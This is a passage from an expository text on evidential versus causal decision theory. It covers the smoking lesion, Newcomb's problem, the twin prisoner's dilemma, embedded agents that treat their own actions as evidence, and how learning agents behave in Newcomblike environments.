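The defence also requires a lot of introspection. Huttegger points out that Eells's basic argument doesn't make clear whether the beliefs and desires in T are those a person starts with or those that emerge during deliberation. Eells did discuss unconscious beliefs, but someone who can't tell a craving from a passing whim will still learn something from finding a cigarette in their hand. Similarly, a network's own answers can be evidence for it if it can't make full use of its stored knowledge. If its answers are right more often than its stated confidence suggests, then giving an answer is some evidence that the answer is right,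 just as a student may reasonably trust a hunch about a date without knowing where it came from.

CDT needs none of this self-knowledge to recommend smoking, which is one reason to prefer it even if the defence succeeds.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reports Eells's claim that in most cases enough self-knowledge stops EDT from "managing the news". But it also notes that an agent with an accurate enough description of itself gives probability zero to any act it won't perform. EDT then has nothing to condition on when it evaluates that act. In the table of cravings, this would happen if everyone with the craving smoked, because the row for those who abstain would be empty. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability.

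Later work has tried to strengthen the defence. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a loop in which a person treats their leaning towards an act as evidence, recalculates, and leans again. He also showed that, on Eells's own assumptions, this process doesn't reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger dropped one of those assumptions and got much wider agreement, including in Newcomb's problem. The remaining conflicts arise only when people expect not to be fully effective as agents. Khan tested Huttegger's approach on a puzzle in which Death predicts where a traveller will be, and found that agreement there needs further assumptions that are hard to justify.

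The person with the weakened will is an example of the remaining kind of case, and they are not deluded. The figures of 62 and 50 percent are true of people like them, who have the same craving and the same gene influencing their choice. Everitt and colleagues present both sides of the argument. Defenders of CDT say that an act under a person's control shouldn't change that person's beliefs about things the act can't affect. Defenders of EDT reply that if the act is more likely with the gene than without it, then it is evidence of the gene, whatever the causal relationship.

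## Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma: when one's own act is good evidence

In the smoking lesion, the statistics that misled EDT described other people. In other problems the statistics are true of the agent who uses them, so the agent's own choice is good evidence about something it can't affect. The best known is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and discussed in Robert Nozick's 1969 essay.

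A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already guessed the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it guessed one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty before the agent chooses. The formulas of Everitt and colleagues then give these expected winnings in dollars:

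| | EDT's score | CDT's score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Take both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Under EDT, the chance of getting the million is 99 percent if the agent takes one box and 1 percent if it takes both. Under CDT, the chance is 50 percent either way, because the choice can't change what is already in the box.

EDT would recommend one-boxing even if the predictor were right only 50.1 percent of the time. CDT recommends two-boxing at any accuracy, since both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether this dominance argument is decisive. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 percent favoured two-boxing, 21.3 percent favoured one-boxing and the rest favoured neither.

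Everitt and colleagues think problems with this structure are fairly common, because when the stakes are high, the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance. For example, employers try to predict whether their staff are trustworthy. Someone with access to an AI system's source code could predict its choices much more accurately.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The same conflict arises when an agent plays against a copy of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use these payoffs for the agent:

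| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent has proof that the other player runs the same program. EDT scores cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, because the copy will do the same as the agent. CDT assigns the copy a fixed probability c of cooperating, so cooperating scores 2c and defecting scores 1 + 2c, which is 1 more whatever c is. Two copies that follow EDT get 2 each, and two that follow CDT get 1 each.

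The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The copy's cooperation is like the million, and the extra 1 from defecting is like the $1,000. The copy doesn't have to be exact, but with these payoffs it has to be more reliable than Newcomb's predictor does. If the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability m, cooperating scores 2m on average and defecting scores 3 − 2m, so EDT recommends cooperating only if m is above 75 percent.

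In a causal graph, the program stands where the air pressure stood in the barometer example:

agent's move ← program → copy's move

Noticing the craving blocked this path in the smoking lesion, but knowing its own program doesn't let an agent block it here. An agent that knew everything its program implied would also know its own move, and would have nothing left to decide. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that standard probability theory puts a Bayesian agent in this position, because it gives every logical truth probability 1. Realistic agents can't work out all the consequences of what they know, so they find out what their program does by deciding. *Embedded Agency* describes such problems as having "several approximately you-shaped pieces in the world", and mentions the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over its exact copies.

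### The cost of ignoring the evidence

In the prize-or-frog game, the model's choice had the same probability wherever the prize was. In Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99 if the opaque box is full and 0.01 if it is empty. Bayes' rule gives

P(full | one-box) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

while removing the factor for the action gives

P(full | do(one-box)) = 0.5

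The 50 percent would be correct if a coin tossed after the prediction determined the agent's choice. If the agent instead decides in the way the predictor anticipated, 99 one-boxers in 100 find the million, so the opaque box is worth $990,000 on average to an agent that takes only that box. If a buyer offers $700,000 for the box before it is opened, an agent that treats its choice as an intervention values the box at $500,000 and sells, losing $290,000 on average. In the prize-or-frog game, by contrast, the agent that treated its choice as evidence made the bad deal.

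The forecast is worse in the same way. Under the standard score, an agent that always one-boxes and gives the million a 50 percent chance loses 1 bit per game, compared with about 0.08 bits for one that gives it a 99 percent chance.

### Three theories for a series of choices

When an agent makes several choices in a row, it needs a rule for what counts as evidence at each step. Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways to extend EDT and one to extend CDT. All three score a plan by working through it one outcome at a time:

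V(past) = Σ P(o | …) × [u(o) + V(past, a, o)]

Here a is the next action under the plan, o is the next outcome and u(o) is its utility. The theories differ only in the probability of o. With θ for the hidden state, the probabilities are

action-evidential: Σ P(θ | past, a) × P(o | θ, past, a)

policy-evidential: Σ P(θ | past, plan) × P(o | θ, past, plan)

causal: Σ P(θ | past) × P(o | θ, past, a)

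where each sum runs over the values of θ. An action-evidential agent treats its next action as evidence about θ. A policy-evidential agent also counts the actions it plans to take later, and a causal agent counts neither. CDT has no separate version for whole plans, because Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the later actions gives the same forecast as intervening on the next one.

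The theories come apart when the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. These are the dollar values of four plans, again with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
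| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Deciding to look gives no evidence about the contents, so the action-evidential agent expects to find the million half the time if it looks. The policy-evidential agent also considers what it will do afterwards, but it can't keep to a plan of looking and then taking one box. Once it has seen the contents, its choice gives no further evidence about them, and it will want the extra $1,000. Everitt and colleagues rule out plans that an agent would later abandon, so both evidential agents leave the lid closed and take one box. The action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 not to look. The causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, and takes both boxes.

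The two evidential theories recommend different actions in the example of the doctor and the kitten, where Everitt and colleagues set the doctor's fee at 4 and the penalty for being ill at 10. The action-evidential agent scores skipping the doctor at −4.3 and the policy-evidential agent at −3.5, so only the policy-evidential agent skips the visit. However, the −3.5 depends on giving the agent a second, meaningless choice after it falls ill and conditioning on that choice too, which halves the weight of the cases where it falls ill. Without the extra choice, the score would be about −5.1, and both agents would see the doctor.

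### The causal reply

Defenders of CDT can agree that one-boxers usually find the million, but they deny that this is a reason to one-box, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. According to Everitt and colleagues, many philosophers insist that two-boxing is rational "even if it means you end up poor". On this view, the predictor rewards people for being disposed to one-box, and anyone who wants the money should acquire that disposition before the prediction.

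CDT does recommend this where it is possible. In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. The fine makes one-boxing the better choice, and the predictor will know that. The causal agent signs because signing is worth $700,000, more than the $501,000 it expects from refusing and taking both boxes. An evidential agent keeps its $300,000 because it expects to one-box anyway.

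The version in which the agent can look inside the opaque box also helps the causal side. An evidential agent would take both boxes whether it saw a million or nothing, yet it takes only one as long as it doesn't know which it would see. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent that knows its copy reasons as it does will expect the copy to defect. It then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it defects. Its forecast is correct and its move is the best reply, though both copies would be better off if they had cooperated.

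Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility an agent gets by following it. By that standard, CDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and EDT does badly in the kitten problems, and they conclude that neither is the final answer. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also holds that neither theory accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

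### Agents that include themselves in their hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a general theory of learning on the evidential side. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment. Their "embedded" agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which specifies how the environment responds and also how the agent itself acts. It updates the weight of a universe λ twice at each step, once after its own action a and once after the observation o that follows:

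weight after acting ∝ old weight × λ(a | past)

weight after observing ∝ weight after acting × λ(o | past, a)

Ortega and colleagues warn against the first of these updates. Meulemans and colleagues consider using the do-operator to remove it, so that the agent updates only on observations, but they give two reasons for keeping it. It makes possible forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and it is closer to how current foundation models work, since these estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. With the update kept, the agent chooses its actions by action-evidential decision theory.

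Updating on one's own action makes a difference only if the agent's beliefs about itself and about the environment are linked. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the two are independent at the start, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one, because its actions give it evidence only about its own policy. The beliefs can be linked if the agent thinks another agent may be a copy of it, may come from the same base model, or may have found the same solution to a similar problem.

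The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. The players are copies, but neither knows it. Each assigns probability b to the other being a copy, and otherwise expects an unrelated player who cooperates with probability q. Cooperating is worth 2b + 2(1 − b)q, and defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − b)q, so the agent cooperates when b is above one half.

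Suppose b starts at 20 percent. Suppose also that, of the unrelated players the agent considers possible, 50 percent would defect in the first round, 30 percent in the first two and 20 percent in the first three. Since both copies follow the same program, they always make the same move, and each round of matching moves raises b:

| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
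|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 56% | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both cooperate. If the starting value of b is too low, they never do. For example, if 10 percent of unrelated players would defect forever, two copies that start with b below about 9 percent will also defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues favour simple hypotheses, and they argue for a high starting value because the description of a universe with two identical agents is only about half as long as that of one with two different agents.

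In this game, the agent can easily correct a mistaken belief that the other player is a copy. The policies in the example are deterministic, so the first round in which the players' moves differ proves that the other player is not a copy.

### Beliefs about moves that nobody makes

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not one, since either player could gain by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues define an "embedded equilibrium", which allows for the possibility that when one player changes move, the other does too. If two copies of an agent each believe that their moves will always match, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

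They also define a weaker, subjective version, in which each player's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match everything that actually happens. They prove that embedded agents in a long repeated game come arbitrarily close to this subjective equilibrium if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe. If the agents all start with the same beliefs, their behaviour also comes close to a full embedded equilibrium.

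Two copies that always cooperate never test the belief "if I defected, it would too". Meulemans and colleagues handle this by giving mutual defection a tiny probability and letting it shrink to zero, which determines the belief without providing any evidence for it. In their most general setting, where agents must also learn what rewards to expect, they prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic strategies, some beliefs would make those strategies a subjective equilibrium. An agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be a disaster, and so never try one.

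An ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate in this setting, by coming to believe that its move causes the other player's. This belief is false, but it leads to the same forecasts as those of an embedded agent that treats its move as evidence. A network that outputs only forecasts could be reasoning in either way.

### Do the two recommendations conflict?

Marcus Hutter co-wrote the papers by Ortega, Everitt and Meulemans and their colleagues. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model must treat its actions as interventions once it has generated them, while the embedded agent treats its actions as evidence. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different factors in Bayes' rule.

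In the report by Ortega and colleagues, the factor for an action is the expert's rule, P(a | θ), which is false for the model's own actions. In the embedded agent, the factor λ(a | past) describes how the agent itself would act in universe λ. This description can be true, and the convergence proofs assume that one of the universes on the list is true in every respect, including how the agent acts.

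An imitator in the five-armed bandit violates that assumption. It has five hypotheses, one for each arm that might be the best, and in all five an informed expert pulls the arms. None of them covers its actual situation, in which an uninformed player pulls the arms.

Adding such a universe would let the agent discover its mistake. In repeated rounds of the prize-or-frog game, an agent might start out 99 percent sure that the player is an expert who picks the right box nine times in ten. Its only other hypothesis is that the player guesses. Its choice of box doesn't change the odds that the player is an expert, because both kinds of player pick each box half the time. But each prize multiplies those odds by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each frog multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). After ten rounds with five prizes, the odds have fallen from 99:1 to 0.6:1. The agent's forecast of a prize has fallen from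 90 percent to 65 percent, and it continues towards 50.

If the agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings are correct, the two approaches agree whenever its choices are unrelated to θ. In that case, the embedded agent's first update, on its own action, doesn't change its beliefs about the environment, and the rest of its updating follows Ortega and Braun's Bayesian control rule. The two approaches differ when a copy of the agent or a good predictor is involved, because the agent's choice is then real evidence about θ.

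Meulemans and colleagues' second reason is harder to accept for models trained on other people's records. They regard the embedded agent as an idealised model of today's agents, which also predict actions and observations together. But these models estimate conditional probabilities from data that someone else produced, which causes self-delusion. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation of their agent, such as a neural network, will probably not have the true universe among its hypotheses. They prove that linked beliefs predict at least as well on average as the same beliefs with the links removed. However, the average is over the universes the agent considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks they are, so the result doesn't protect an agent whose weights are badly wrong.

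### Evidence borrowed from other people

A model trained on other people's games can wrongly treat its own choice as evidence of the same kind as theirs. Suppose a predictor has interviewed thousands of people and guessed their choices in Newcomb's problem with 99 percent accuracy. A model learns from the records and then takes a turn. The predictor can't read the model, so it tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. If the model conditions on its own choice, it expects $990,000 from one-boxing and takes one box. That choice costs it only $1,000, but the model will also refuse to sell the box for $700,000, when the box is worth $500,000 on average.

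The loss can be larger in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the records come from pairs of close friends, who made the same move 95 percent of the time. The model predicts an average payoff of 1.9 from cooperating and 1.1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If its opponent is a program that always defects, the model gets 0 when it could have had 1 by defecting.

An agent that never treats its own choice as evidence can make the opposite mistake. If it maximises its reward and meets an exact copy, it will defect and get 1 when it could have got 2 by cooperating. Whether its choice is good evidence about the other player's depends on how the other player came to choose, and records of other people's games aren't enough to determine that. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) notes that decision theorists have apparently never given a formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities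 in such problems. It proposes agents that learn to make these decisions from experience. Their choices generally agree with EDT, but they are guaranteed to behave reasonably only in the long run.

### Learning from one's own games

Experience doesn't always lead to EDT's answer. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied value-based learners, which keep an estimate of what each action earns and mostly choose the action with the highest one. Their predictor knows the agent's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action, but can't foresee the random draw. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, and the averages are

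one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 5 + 10p

the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10. But the learner compares the two actions at a given p, and at every p two-boxing earns 5 more. If it starts at p = 0.5, it estimates 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, and it earns 7.5 on average. As it shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner ends up earning 5.

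Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best one given that it follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it, so the learner can settle only on defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

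The learner agrees with CDT because its action is a random draw. Once the probabilities are fixed, the draw is no evidence about the box, just as in the prize-or-frog game. The evidence is in the probabilities, which the predictor has read. An agent that doesn't know its own probabilities can still learn something from a draw. If it thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, drawing "one-box" raises the probability of 0.9 to 90 percent, and the chance of a full box from 50 to 82 percent. The agent learns less from each new draw as it becomes more certain of its own probabilities.

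Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor could foresee each draw with fixed accuracy, the payoffs would depend only on the action. The same learner would then find that one-boxing earns more and choose it. In the harder version, learners built by other researchers do better by assigning values to whole policies. Such a learner compares its earnings as a one-boxer with its earnings as a two-boxer, and usually converges on the policy that EDT ranks highest.

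Bell and colleagues give the example of a company that makes its self-driving cars choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful style causes fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys. The company then makes all its cars careful, and people find out. Drivers start cutting in front of the cars, journeys take much longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears. The experiment correctly measured what happens when a car drives carefully for a day, but the company needed to know what happens when everyone expects its cars to be careful.
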